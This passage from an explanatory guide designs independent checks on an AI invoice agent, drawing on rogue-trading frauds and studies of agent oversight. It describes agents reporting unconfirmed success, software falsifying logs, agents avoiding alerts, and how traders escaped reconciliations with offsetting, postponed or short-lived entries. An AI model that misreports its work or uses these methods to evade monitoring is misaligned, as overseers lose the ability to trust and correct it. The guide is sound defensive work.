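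A reconciliation therefore has to run in both directions. Checking each entry in the company's records against outside records exposes false entries, while checking the outside records against the company's exposes entries the company left out.

### Exchange rates from the trader's computer

Allfirst needed current exchange rates every day to value Rusnak's trades. The middle office used to print them from Reuters, the financial data service, and check them by hand. In 2000 an analyst there wanted to automate this. Rusnak said he needed the rates himself to monitor his risk limit and suggested supplying them from one of his own files. From then on, the rates went from Reuters to Rusnak's terminal, to his personal computer's hard disk, and then to a database that all three offices used.

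In July 2000 an analyst from a separate risk assessment group wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure," and added that traders could manipulate the rates. When she asked why the back office did not get the rates independently, a colleague told her that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate feed.

In the spring of 2001 she and her successor asked Rusnak for the spreadsheet. The cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies he traded most, took their values from his computer, bypassing Reuters. Even then, the back office did not switch to a protected disk for the rates until October 2001, fourteen months after the first warning, and the rates were still downloaded at Rusnak's terminal.

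AIB's experts later established that Rusnak had manipulated prices, which helped him appear to stay within his monthly loss limit of $200,000. He seems to have stopped in April 2001, at about the time the analysts obtained the spreadsheet. Internal auditors were reassured because his prices matched independent ones when the bank made the repair, but that comparison could not reveal his earlier manipulation.

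Auditors had also checked the wrong rates. In 1998 they criticised the back office for getting its monthly rates from traders, and two years later they verified that the monthly rates now came from an independent source, but the daily rates did not.

### Late trades that never happened

Rusnak corrupted the bank's value-at-risk calculation in a similar way. Value at risk estimates how much a set of trades could lose in bad market conditions. Allfirst calculated it by simulating 1,000 possible market movements and taking the tenth-worst result. Rusnak's share of the value-at-risk limit was $1.55 million.

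An employee in the middle office was supposed to check this figure independently, but she used a spreadsheet that took data from Rusnak's computer. The spreadsheet included false "holdover" trades, which he said he had made after the day's cut-off time. Because these trades appeared to offset his real bets, the simulation could work perfectly and still produce a figure that was far too low.

AIB staff later sampled 58 days from a three-month period and found holdover positions on 52 of them. Rusnak sometimes left the same position in place for three days in a row. Genuine late trades would have appeared in the trading system the next day, and these never did. The auditors and the middle office knew that he often reported late trades, but nobody checked whether they had appeared.

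Rusnak also lowered the figure with false entries that he reversed before the monthly settlement.

### What a larger audit sample would have found

In August 2000 Allfirst's auditors picked 25 transactions to see whether the back office had confirmed them properly. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books at the time were false.

Suppose 31 of the 63 options were false and 32 were genuine. If the auditors had picked two at random, the chance that both were genuine would have been 32/63 × 31/62, or 25.4%, so they would have had a 74.6% chance of finding at least one false one.

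| Currency options sampled | Chance of finding a false one | Investigators' figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | None given |
| 2 | 74.6% | About 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% | About 86% |
| 5 | 97.1% | Over 95% |

The figures agree closely. The small difference for a sample of three would disappear if 30 of the options were false instead of 31.

Most of the 25 items in the sample were exchange-traded products, which carried little risk of a false confirmation. Only one was a currency option, so the sample could catch at most one false option. If all 25 had been currency options, the chance of missing every false one would have been less than one in a billion.

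These odds assume that auditors who pick a false option will recognise it, but Rusnak allegedly arranged for a false option to be confirmed. The Maryland federal grand jury's indictment, *United States of America v. John M. Rusnak*, charges that in January 2001 he rented a mailbox in New York under the name David Russell and gave the bank that name and address as the contact for a fictitious option. According to the indictment, when a letter came asking Russell to confirm the option, Rusnak signed the confirmation and sent it directly to the bank's outside auditors. The auditors received a direct reply from the supposed counterparty, but the request had gone to an address the trader supplied. Anyone who confirms a transaction therefore also has to find the contact details independently.

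Sampling is also much less effective when false entries are rare. Suppose the invoice agent makes 200 payments in four weeks and two of them are wrong. A random sample of 25 has only a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and the company would have to check 155 payments to raise that to 95%. Software can easily compare all 200 with the bank's records. The company should save sampling for checks that take a person's time, such as phoning suppliers, and concentrate on the riskiest payments, such as those to new suppliers or changed bank accounts.

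### Tracing data to its origin

One way to test a check is to trace each piece of data it uses back to its origin and ask at every point whether the party being checked can create or alter it. This test would have exposed both of Allfirst's corrupted inputs. Rusnak could alter the exchange rates at his terminal and again on his hard disk, and he made up the late trades himself.

An agent should count as having write access to data if it can delete or delay the data, or choose which file or address the checker consults. An agent that cannot alter a bank statement may still be able to decide which month's statement the bookkeeper sees. The checker's evidence should trace back to someone outside the agent's control who observed the event, such as the bank that sent the money or the warehouse worker who unpacked the goods.

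If the agent can change data at some point between the source and the checker, the checker should get the data from an earlier point. Storing the data more securely afterwards doesn't help, because the agent may already have changed it.

| Data | A path that fails | Where the agent can write | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | The agent downloads the statement and saves it for the bookkeeper | The saved copy | The bookkeeper's own login at the bank |
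| Delivery receipt | The supplier emails a delivery note, and the agent files it | The filed copy | The warehouse's own count, in a system where the agent can only read |
| Test results | The agent runs the tests and reports the result | The tests, the expected answers and the report | Tests that the IT provider runs from its own copy |
| Logs | The agent's software writes a file on its own computer | The file | Records kept by the bank, the mail server and the model's provider |

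The delivery receipt could also be forged before it reaches the agent. Someone who can send a false invoice can send a false delivery note with it, so the receipt would not prove delivery even if the agent filed it faithfully.

Even a genuine bank statement confirms only that money moved. In the earlier example, the agent paid €4,200 twice and made up an invoice number for the second payment. The ledger and the bank statement both show two payments, so they match. The supplier's statement shows two payments but only one invoice, so the bookkeeper also needs the supplier to confirm what the payments were for.

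### Confirming a delivery

Agents can report a delivery that has not happened, even after checking. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, asked agents built on seven models to copy a file to another storage site and confirm that it had arrived. The copy had to arrive within 30 seconds. In 56 runs without artificial faults, the agents wrongly reported success 21 times.

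The agents had looked at something first in 20 of those 21 runs:

- Six saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway.
- Five took the acceptance of the transfer request as proof of arrival.
- Five confirmed files that did arrive, but after the deadline.
- Four looked at the total size of a folder instead of the file.

An invoice agent would make a similar mistake if it treated a courier's booking as proof that the goods had come.

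Giving the agents the exact target, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking reduced missed deadlines from 23 in 56 runs to 8. But the agents still reported success in six of those eight.

In other runs, a separate program queried the storage service directly and accepted a task as complete only after it found the file. If the file was missing, the program had the agent try again or waited longer. It accepted 109 of 112 runs and marked the other three as unverified, and no later observation contradicted an acceptance. This added 5% to 17% to the cost of running the two models with separate billing. The program checked the file's size but not its contents.

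The timing of a check also matters. In a second task, the agents had to delete a file from every site. A single check made when the agent reported success missed 9 of the 16 failed deletions. A company should likewise recheck its bank account a few days after a payment, in case the money has been returned.

### Confirming a test result

Suppose the invoice agent also maintains the script that matches invoices to purchase orders, and the company tests each new version on old invoices. The agent might change the tests, but even tests it hasn't changed can be misleading.

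*Incident-Arena* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to repair a database while a hidden program restored the fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after testing the database during the brief moment when it worked. Checks on the actual state of the database rejected all 11 reports. When nothing restored the fault, the agents repaired it and reported this correctly in all 17 runs, so they do not seem to have been generally careless.

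Agents can also claim more in their reports than their tests established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between what an agent did and the broader result it claims. For example, someone can check the claim that "the new script matched 40 old invoices correctly", but "the script works" also covers invoices that nobody tried.

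*StateAct* (2026) describes a useful design for the checker. When an agent reports that it has finished, a separate checker receives the original task and access to the computer, but not the agent's plan or explanation. It has to find the finished work itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created, so it would have rejected Rusnak's spreadsheet of late trades.

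### What an append-only log adds

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or remove old ones. One common way to detect changes is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. More elaborate versions are efficient enough for very large logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites one that needs only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

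Protecting audit records from later changes is a standard requirement. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to NIST's security controls, which cover both separation of duties and the protection of audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. A protected log would have helped investigators at Allfirst by preserving the entries Rusnak reversed, but it would also have preserved his false options exactly as he entered them.

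In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on the software that runs an agent's model, calls its tools and writes its log. They made one such program falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out something the model had written, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the program's own hash chain check. A second log, kept by a separate process, exposed all 28 falsifications.

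Comparing a log with the second log was also a much better way to find changes than reading it carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered other logs in one place each, the AI model that was best of three at telling altered logs from clean ones noticed 49% of the changes and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean logs. In a later trial, with rules fixed in advance, an automatic comparison with the second log found 64 of 66 changes and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

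Logs can be incomplete without any tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, the log from a widely used program called SWE-agent omitted actions that its model had requested, because the program had blocked them without recording the request or the block. In all 16 agent frameworks that the researchers examined, only the software that ran the agent wrote the log.

A single writer may be acceptable, depending on whom the company wants to check. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the software signs a receipt for every tool call with a key that the model does not have. This prevents the planner from inventing a call, but it does not protect against faulty software or a dishonest team running it.

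A log with a perfect hash chain can also be missing events that never reached it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that checking the log alone cannot establish that it is complete. Suppose a company says that its bookkeeper approved every payment the agent made last week, and the log lists 50 payments, all approved. The agent may have made only those 50, or it may have made a 51st without approval and left it out. The log would be identical in both cases, so reading it cannot show which one happened.

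A reviewer can use the bank's list of payments to check the company's claim that every payment was approved. If the record of approvals is complete, one payment without an approval disproves the claim. To support the claim, the reviewer needs a list that would include every payment and has to match each one to an approval. If the agent can also pay from a second account, the first bank's list isn't enough to support the claim.

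Even a second log can contain a false result if it records the result after it has been altered. In another experiment by Dai and colleagues, the software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the log of messages to and from the model contained the false result. A log made where the test program ran showed the failure, which exposed the change in all 11 cases.

### What the other party can confirm

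Asking the other party directly is the closest equivalent to the calls that exposed Rusnak. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes automating this. Each service an agent uses would sign a receipt for what it received, encrypt it so only the agent's owner could read it, and add it to a public log. The agent and its operator could not forge a receipt because they would lack the service's key. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond of computing time, but no service had adopted the system when Figuera described it. For now, a company has to rely on its bank's records and its suppliers' statements.

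Direct confirmation also has gaps. Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with the agent's operator, that receipts could go missing, and that actions that never reach a service leave no receipt. Someone who forges an invoice will also confirm it when asked. And a supplier can confirm only its own dealings with the company, so it would not know if the agent paid €9,600 to someone else.

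Each working day, the small company can use software that the agent cannot change to download its payments directly from the bank and check that every payment in the bank's records appears in the ledger, and vice versa. If the ledger lists ten payments and the bank lists eleven, the bookkeeper investigates the extra payment that day.

Once a month, the bookkeeper asks the largest suppliers, and a few others chosen at random, for a full statement of invoices and payments. The bookkeeper takes the contact details from the original contracts and has the replies sent to a mailbox the agent cannot open. The request should not include the company's own figures, because a supplier in a hurry may agree with them without checking. The bookkeeper can use the statements to find both the €4,200 the company paid twice and any invoice the agent never recorded.

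## Checking entries that are late, cancelled, postponed or internal

The bookkeeper's daily comparison with the bank covers only what is in the ledger when it runs. If it runs at six in the evening, it will miss a false entry that someone makes at ten in the morning and removes at four. It will also miss an entry dated next week, which the software has to leave out because the bank can't have a record of that payment yet.

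Almost every check runs at a certain time and on a certain class of entries, so someone who knows both can keep a false entry from being checked. Traders at Société Générale, UBS and Macquarie did this for months or years, although other people at each bank were responsible for confirming, reconciling and valuing their trades.

### Kerviel's cancelled trades

Jérôme Kerviel worked at Société Générale on a desk that sold turbo warrants, which are options that lapse early if a share or an index crosses a set price. His job included making trades to offset the risk of those sales. From 2005 he also made hidden bets on which way shares and share indices would move. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bought €49 billion of index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a share index. The bank discovered them and sold them over three days, losing €6.4 billion. Kerviel's hidden profit of €1.5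 billion from 2007 reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

The main source for Kerviel's methods is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspection department. The report documents the entries in detail, although how much his managers tolerated is disputed.

A bet of that size would normally appear in the bank's risk reports. Kerviel hid it by entering a false trade in the opposite direction, so that the reports showed the two cancelling out. The inspectors counted 947 such trades. Each one had to disappear before anybody tried to confirm or settle it. Kerviel would cancel the trade in time and replace it with a new one. He chose kinds of trade that gave him time to do this:

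| Kind of false trade | Check that would have exposed it | When the check took place |
|---|---|---|
| Start date about 30 days ahead | Confirmation with the other party | About five days before the start date |
| Trade with ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank | Comparison with the subsidiary's books | Monthly |
| Placeholder such as "pending" instead of a counterparty's name | Questions about differences between the front-office and back-office systems | When staff reached that item |

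All three had legitimate uses. For example, staff used "pending" when the bank had not yet added a new client to its database. The counterparty field was blank in 358 of the 947 trades, and the inspectors accepted that a few of those might be real booking errors.

### The Solarworld pair

The cancelled trades hid bets that were still open. Once Kerviel closed a bet, he also had a real profit or loss to hide, so he entered a false purchase and a false sale of the same number of shares at different prices.

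The report's example, dated 1 March 2007, uses shares in the company Solarworld:

- He "bought" 2,266,500 shares at €63, for €142,789,500.
- He "sold" 2,266,500 shares at €53, for €120,124,500.
- The pair left him with no shares and a false loss of €22,665,000.

The risk reports showed nothing, because the two trades left no position. The profit reports showed a loss, which was what Kerviel wanted, because his hidden bets had made more money than he could explain. The false loss appears in his February results, and an equal false gain cancels it in March. The inspectors worked out what one of his main portfolios had really earned that quarter:

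| 2007 | Result shown | Effect of false entries | Result without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | €0.6 million | +€16.3 million | –€15.7 million |
| February | €1.0 million | –€44.0 million | +€45.0 million |
| March | €1.4 million | +€29.3 million | –€27.8 million |

Anyone who read only the first column would have seen a small, steady profit.

The inspectors counted 115 transactions of this type, though it is unclear whether they counted pairs or single trades. A simple comparison with market prices would have caught many of them. For example, the two Solarworld prices are €10 apart, so at least one must have been well away from the market price.

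### Provisions between month-ends

Kerviel's third technique was to enter "provisions", which required no trade. A provision is an adjustment that corrects a known error in how the software values a position. Only trading assistants were supposed to enter provisions, but the software let traders enter them too. Other staff checked provisions only at the end of the month.

Most provisions were for tens or hundreds of thousands of euros, and few exceeded €1 million. The inspectors found at least nine that probably served to hide Kerviel's profits, and these ranged from €63 million to almost €1.5 billion. Six of the nine lasted three days or less. Eight began and ended within the same calendar month. The ninth was in place overnight on 31 July 2007, so it either escaped the month-end check or ended before staff did the check.

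### The checks Société Générale lacked

The inspectors found that staff had mostly followed the bank's procedures, although they had received many alerts and rarely tested Kerviel's explanations. But the procedures did not include any check on:

- trades that someone had cancelled or changed
- trades with a postponed start date
- trades with a placeholder as the counterparty
- positions with a high nominal value, meaning the full value of the contracts
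- provisions and similar entries during the month.

The inspectors thought these checks would probably have revealed the fraud. They already knew what to look for, but the checks match Kerviel's methods closely enough to make their conclusion convincing.

The lack of a check on nominal value was especially costly. The desk had a €125 million limit on its *net* position, which is purchases minus sales. Kerviel's manager checked that limit properly, but the calculation included the false trades, so the result could be within the limit while Kerviel held futures worth almost 400 times the limit. A *gross* total adds purchases and sales together. With €49 billion of real purchases and €49 billion of false sales, the net position is zero and the gross position is €98 billion.

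The bank also had records of its margin deposits on futures, which false trades could not reduce because the deposits depend on the real contracts. From April 2007, Kerviel's main book accounted for about a quarter of the deposits that the bank's equity derivatives division paid through its Frankfurt broker, and for as much as 60% in early November. The broker listed the deposits by account every day, but the staff who arranged them looked only at the total and didn't know that one account was used only for Kerviel's book.

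Société Générale added most of the missing checks within a few months. The accounting firm PwC (2008) reviewed them that April and found the work unfinished. Technical problems had delayed the gross limit in the equities division, where Kerviel had worked. Staff in the bond and currency division could not carry out the new check on postponed trades because they had a large backlog of unmatched ones. Some of the new reports included many routine trades, which made the suspicious ones harder to find.

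### UBS's one-sided trades

Kweku Adoboli was a trader on UBS's exchange-traded funds (ETF) desk in London. ETFs are investment funds whose shares trade like a company's. In September 2011 UBS discovered his unauthorised positions, which cost it $2.3 billion. The main accounts are the *Final Notice* (2012) from the FSA, then the UK's financial regulator, and *UBS trading losses in London* (2012) from FINMA, its Swiss counterpart. The two regulators had jointly asked for an independent investigation.

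In November 2012 a London court convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud by abuse of position and sentenced him to seven years in prison. It acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. The description of his entries here therefore comes from the regulators' findings.

Adoboli's real positions were mostly in index futures. According to the FSA, he disguised them in several ways:

- **Internal trades with one side.** When one desk sells to another, both should have an entry. UBS's risk system let a trader give the other side simply as "internal", without naming a desk or creating a matching entry. A false internal sale could therefore offset a real purchase, and no other desk would have a record to dispute.
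- **Late booking.** Real futures trades went into the settlement system on time but reached the front-office risk system late. In the meantime, Adoboli could manipulate the profit that the risk system showed.
- **Postponed settlement.** He entered ETF trades that had no outside counterparty and gave them distant settlement dates.

Adoboli also persuaded the staff who checked profits to leave some results out temporarily. In August 2011 he asked them to suspend $1.6 billion. FINMA reports that they accepted his promise to correct the "booking errors" soon. Until 18 August the daily profit report did not list such suspensions separately.

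Unlike Société Générale, UBS had reports on late, cancelled and amended trades. But when a supervisor in New York took over the desk in April 2011, the report on ETF trades kept going to the previous supervisor in London. The report on futures did not work until 26 August, and after that it went only to the traders, so the new supervisor received neither. FINMA adds that UBS failed to produce one important control report for several months and that nobody noticed.

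In July 2008, prompted by the Kerviel case, UBS's risk staff reviewed the bank's defences and found that the reports on cancelled and amended trades were not identifying abnormal trading. A follow-up in December 2010 concluded that a new computer system had improved matters, but this was the system that sent the reports to the wrong people. Adoboli's concealment had begun between the two reviews, in December 2008, though on a much smaller scale than later.

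### Macquarie's moving clearing dates

In June 2020 supervisors at the Australian bank Macquarie told Travis Klein, a junior trader in London, to reduce the risk in his freight trades. He entered false trades to make it look as if he had, and then kept entering them to hide his losses. Macquarie later found that he had entered 426 false trades between 17 June 2020 and 23 February 2022. It lost about $57.8 million when it closed his positions.

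The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA, investigated the case. Klein admitted what he had done, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to him lists three controls he bypassed.

The end-of-day reconciliation compared trades in Macquarie's system with the exchanges' records. For the first few weeks, Klein's false trades showed up as differences, and he had to cancel them when someone asked. But the reconciliation left out trades with a future clearing date, because the exchange would not have them yet, and no other check covered them. A member of the operations staff had mentioned this exclusion to Klein on 16 June, as a way to avoid needless differences on trades that would reach the exchange later. From late July, he gave his false trades a clearing date at least one day ahead and kept postponing it. He did this for 420 of the 426 trades.

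The daily profit reconciliation compared Klein's estimate with the bank's figure. Staff had to ask about backdated trades only when their net effect on profit was more than $50,000. Klein asked staff for the threshold two weeks before his first false trade, and they told him. He then entered false trades that offset one another and kept the net effect below the threshold. On 23 November 2021 he made more than $50 million of backdated changes and said he had entered the wrong close-out date, and staff did not challenge this.

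Macquarie also valued Klein's trades using brokers' price quotes, which a separate team was supposed to obtain or test independently. Klein supplied 73 quotes himself and falsified at least 46 of them, much as Rusnak had supplied Allfirst's exchange rates.

Macquarie also sent supervisors a weekly list of cancelled, amended and backdated trades, which should have revealed the moving dates. Between June 2020 and December 2021 Klein accounted for 9,269 of the 13,311 such changes on his desk, or 70%, counting both real and false trades. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank explains why his supervisors didn't see this. Until May 2021 the weekly list left out futures that cleared through an exchange, as Klein's false trades appeared to do. After that the software included them but marked them as explained because the end-of-day reconciliation was assumed to cover them, though it did not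 cover those with future dates. The full list ran to thousands of lines, so supervisors relied on a summary, which never highlighted these trades.

A committee had approved these rules in November 2020 while it still had questions about whether the reconciliation worked. This mistake is easy to make when different teams run different checks. If one check leaves something out because another is meant to cover it, somebody has to put a test entry through both to see whether either catches it.

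Macquarie already knew about several of the weaknesses. Two outside reviews, completed in December 2019 and January 2020, had criticised its controls on unauthorised trading, and in February 2020 its internal auditors found gaps in the reports on cancelled trades. The bank set up a project to fix these problems but gave it few dedicated staff and no clear overall plan. The FCA's *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures* (2024) concludes that prompt fixes could have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. Macquarie (2024) points out that it detected the trading itself. A routine risk report had shown a breached limit after Klein closed a false trade and reopened it the same day.

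The news article *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls* reports that after the Kerviel case, firms in London identified cancelled and corrected trades as a possible gap in their own controls.

### The same gaps around an agent

An AI agent can leave the same kinds of gap without trying to hide anything. Software often undoes a step that failed, deletes its temporary files or puts a task off until later. If the invoice agent does any of these with payments or records, a check may miss something important:

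| Entry at a bank | What the invoice agent might do | Check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled trade | Change a supplier's account number, pay, and change it back | A nightly comparison of the supplier file |
| Cancelled trade | Delete a disputed invoice from a shared folder | A count of the unpaid invoices in the folder |
| Postponed trade | Schedule a transfer for next month | A daily limit that counts only money sent today |
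| Short-lived provision | Create a user account, approve a payment with it, and close it | A monthly review of user accounts |
| One-sided internal trade | Ask another agent to verify a delivery, and be the only one to record the answer | A comparison of the ledger with the bank |
| Late booking | Pay on 31 March and record the payment on 1 April | The March total in the ledger |

Stopping an agent may not cancel the jobs it has already scheduled. Suppose the owner stops the agent on Monday because something looks wrong. A transfer it scheduled for Thursday may still go out, because the scheduling program runs separately and has its own password. Whoever stops an agent therefore needs a list of everything it has scheduled.

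Calls between agents are easy to overlook because they stay inside the company, as Kerviel's trades with ClickOptions did. If the invoice agent logs that a delivery agent confirmed the arrival of 40 boxes, the company needs the delivery agent's own record of the question and the answer.

### Recording both sides and keeping cancelled entries

The checks that follow all depend on complete records, so a company should arrange those first. Each side of an internal transaction needs its own entry, made by software the other side can't control. The system should refuse any entry that lists the other side as "internal" or "pending", or at least give it a deadline. A real client missing from the database should need a placeholder for only a day or two.

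Next, the company should keep every cancelled or changed entry. The record should include the old value, the new value, the time and who made the change. For the supplier's account number, it would show two changes ten minutes apart with a payment between them, a pattern that software can look for. Deleted files can stay for, say, 90 days in a folder that the agent cannot open. The company should also keep the records of closed user accounts.

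These records are useful only if somebody can read them, and Macquarie's ran to thousands of lines, which was too many. A short report counting all changes for each person or agent would have made Klein stand out from the others on his desk. The report should go to someone outside the work it covers who knows when to expect it and will ask questions if it doesn't arrive.

### Watching gross as well as net amounts

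A net total is useful for finding, for example, how much the company has spent after refunds. But two false entries of equal size and opposite sign don't change it, however large they are. A gross total ignores the signs, so every extra entry makes it larger.

For an agent, the company can calculate both totals from the full record, including cancelled entries. It should do this separately for each agent and each supplier account, because a large total can hide one unusual part, as it did with Kerviel's deposits. Any threshold that triggers questions should apply to the gross amount too. Macquarie's $50,000 threshold applied only to the net effect, so Klein could stay below it with offsetting entries of any size.

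The drawback is false alarms, because a busy week or a batch of corrected invoices will raise the gross total for legitimate reasons. PwC recommended that Société Générale refine its thresholds with experience and adjust them for smaller offices, where a limit designed for Paris would rarely catch anything. The small company could use a few months of its own records to set an initial threshold a little above the usual total.

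### The interval between an action and its check

A shorter interval between checks limits how much can go wrong before someone looks, but a check at a predictable time can still be avoided. Klein's reconciliation ran every day, and moving the clearing date forward each time was enough to avoid it.

Varying the time helps against entries that last for days. Suppose Société Générale had checked provisions at the end of one random weekday each month instead of at month-end. The inspectors' dates for the nine provisions give these chances of choosing a day when at least one was in place:

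| Month | Weekdays that ended with a false provision in place | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | 4 of 22 | 18% |
| August 2007 | 14 of 23 | 61% |
| November 2007 | 3 of 22 | 14% |
| January 2008 | 6 of 23 | 26% |
| At least once in the four months | | 80% |

This assumes that Kerviel had no warning and that the staff would have questioned what they found. He might also have used shorter provisions if he had known that the date was random.

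Random timing is much weaker against software, which can make a change and reverse it in seconds. If the agent alters a supplier's account number for ten minutes, a program that checks the file at one random moment each hour has only a 17% chance of seeing the false number. A record of every change would show it each time, so the company should rely on random checks only where it cannot keep such a record. The company should also keep the timetable and the thresholds where the agent can't read them, because an agent that knows them may avoid triggering alerts simply because alerts slow it down.

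Checking an action afterwards is too late if nobody can undo it, so the company can hold such actions until they have been checked. For example, the gate might collect the day's payments and release them at four o'clock, after the bookkeeper's software has compared them with the list of recent changes to supplier details. A person would need to approve urgent payments.

The gate should check a scheduled payment when the agent schedules it and again on the day the money leaves, because the supplier's details may have changed in between. It should also check a new user account that can approve payments before the agent creates it, since the agent could use the account within seconds.

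### One month of the invoice agent's entries

Suppose the gate checks each payment's amount and supplier but has no purchase orders to compare the payment with. Over four weeks, the invoice agent correctly pays 200 invoices, worth €840,000. It also misreads five reminders and pays five €4,200 invoices a second time.

The agent finds that the suppliers' accounts no longer balance, so for each duplicate it enters a refund of €4,200 expected the next day. No refund arrives, because nobody has told the suppliers. The agent's instructions are to leave no overdue items, so every working day it cancels each expected refund and enters a new one dated a day later. It can't edit old entries in the ledger, so each change of date adds two entries of €4,200, one cancelling the old refund and one adding the new one.

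The first three duplicates happen on the Mondays of the first three weeks, and the last two on the Monday of the fourth:

| Week | Net total | Gross total | Cancelled refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €208,000 | €250,000 | 4 |
| 2 | €213,000 | €297,000 | 9 |
| 3 | €207,000 | €333,000 | 14 |
| 4 | €212,000 | €422,000 | 23 |
| Month | €840,000 | €1,302,000 | 50 |

In the first week the correct payments come to €208,000. The duplicate adds €4,200 to the net total, and the expected refund subtracts the same amount. The gross total counts both, which adds €8,400. It also counts the eight entries the agent makes when it changes the date each day from Tuesday to Friday, which add another €33,600.

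A manager who looks at the net total sees four ordinary weeks. The daily comparison with the bank finds nothing either, because both the bank and the ledger show 205 payments and the comparison leaves out the refunds, whose dates are always in the future. The company has overpaid by €21,000, but the ledger shows the money as due back tomorrow.

If the bookkeeper investigates whenever the gross total is more than 10% above the net total, the investigation would start after the first week, when the gross total is 20% higher and only one payment of €4,200 has gone wrong. The number of cancelled refunds would also be a warning, because the company rarely cancels one.

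The gross total would be much less useful if the agent had dated the first refund 30 days ahead. The agent would then not need to change the date, and the first week's gross total would be only 4% above the net total. The bookkeeper therefore also needs a weekly list of entries with future dates, and should ask the supplier about an expected refund when it first appears on the list instead of waiting until it is due.

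## Choosing a checker that does not depend on the agent

The weekly list of future-dated refunds helps only if the bookkeeper questions what is on it. A checker can have its own access and good data and still let a false entry through. It may yield to pressure, such as Rusnak's bullying of the back office at Allfirst. It may gain from agreeing, like a bookkeeper whose bonus depends on how many invoices the company clears. Or it may make the same mistake as the agent, especially if it is another copy of the same model.

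### National Australia Bank's "untouchable" traders

In January 2004 National Australia Bank (NAB) discovered that four traders in Melbourne and London had been hiding losses on currency options. The losses came to A$360 million. The traders had bet that the US dollar would recover from its fall in mid-2003, but it kept falling. The accounting firm PwC, which NAB had hired, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, each investigated and reported that March.

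According to a summary of PwC's findings in The Treasurer (2004), the traders entered false trades or rates at about 8am to change the previous day's profit. Operations staff started checking at 9am, so the traders had an hour to reverse the trades or correct the rates.

The Treasurer adds that the traders found another gap in October 2003, when they noticed that the back office had stopped checking option trades between one part of NAB and another. They could then enter one side of a trade without a matching entry at another desk. Adoboli later used a similar gap at UBS. Euromoney's *National Australia Bank* reports that PwC found 78 of these one-sided option trades in 2003, along with 467 false spot trades, which are currency trades for almost immediate delivery. Most of the loss arose in the last three months of that year. The main cause was the bet on the dollar, but the false trades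 let the traders keep it open.

A working check would have required a matching entry from the other desk for every internal trade. NAB had to tighten its controls on internal trades and confirmations before reopening the options desk, according to *NAB to reopen options desk*.

NAB had five risk committees, two of them at board level, but the head of foreign exchange repeatedly signed off breaches of the desk's risk limits. HCAMag's *Inside NAB's culture nightmare* reports that internal auditors who asked about the desk were "warned off" and told the traders were "untouchable". According to *NAB releases Apra report*, APRA criticised line managers for not questioning warnings from the bank's own risk system, and the trading floor for being dismissive of risk management.

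The traders' standing depended partly on the results they were falsifying. In September 2003 NAB paid them A$790,000 in bonuses, although they had been hiding losses for some time. Every false profit made the traders look more valuable and a challenge from an auditor or a clerk look less reasonable. Sources close to the bank told Lawyers Weekly that key executives and directors had studied the Ludwig report on the earlier Allfirst case, but knowing about it didn't help.

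At NAB, the warning that worked came from outside the formal checks. Ansley reported in the New Zealand Herald that another currency trader had become suspicious and told a superior. Finextra's *NAB purges staff as PwC rogue trading report slams systems and culture* credits junior employees with raising the alarm.

Some of the third parties that supplied NAB with rates for valuing the options may also have colluded with the traders. Both investigations referred to evidence of this, according to FX Markets' *NAB "collusive broker" speculation grows*. At least two traders had emailed schedules of rates to third parties. If a bank then asks those parties for rates, it may get its own traders' figures back. Euromoney's account suggests that false trades did much more than false rates to hide the loss, so collusion over rates was probably a secondary problem at NAB.

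Catherine Walter, the NAB director who chaired its audit committee, wrote to the board on 3 March 2004 that it could not present PwC's report on the losses as independent. Her letter is among papers held by the Australian Parliament. Walter had an interest in the outcome, since NAB replaced her as chair that month. But a bank that hires its own investigator is open to that objection, and the account of the losses is more credible because APRA reached many of the same conclusions.

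### Paying a checker to disagree

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses why a supervisor might side with the person they supervise. Its model has an owner (the "principal"), an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about the agent and can hide it but not forge it. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent can offer the supervisor a share of that money to keep quiet, so that both gain at the owner's expense.

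Suppose an honest report would cost a trader a $100,000 bonus, and the supervisor earns a fixed salary whatever the report contains. The trader can offer the supervisor a favour worth less than $100,000 to hide the evidence, and both will be better off. The owner can prevent this deal by paying the supervisor at least $100,000 for the evidence. The owner can also lower the reward needed by making less of the bonus depend on the report. If only $20,000 is at stake, a $20,000 reward is enough.

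A trader can offer a checker favours other than money, such as help with a promotion or an end to shouting. A checker's pay therefore should not rise with the results of the person they check, and the checker should report to someone who benefits from hearing the truth. The heads of Allfirst's middle and back offices reported to the treasurer, so they lacked the second protection.

A clerk who earns a bonus for each objection may object to valid payments. Tirole's model leaves out this risk because it is built on the assumption that nobody can forge evidence. A company can reduce the risk by rewarding only problems that someone else confirms, or by paying the clerk a fixed salary and protecting them from anyone who wants fewer objections.

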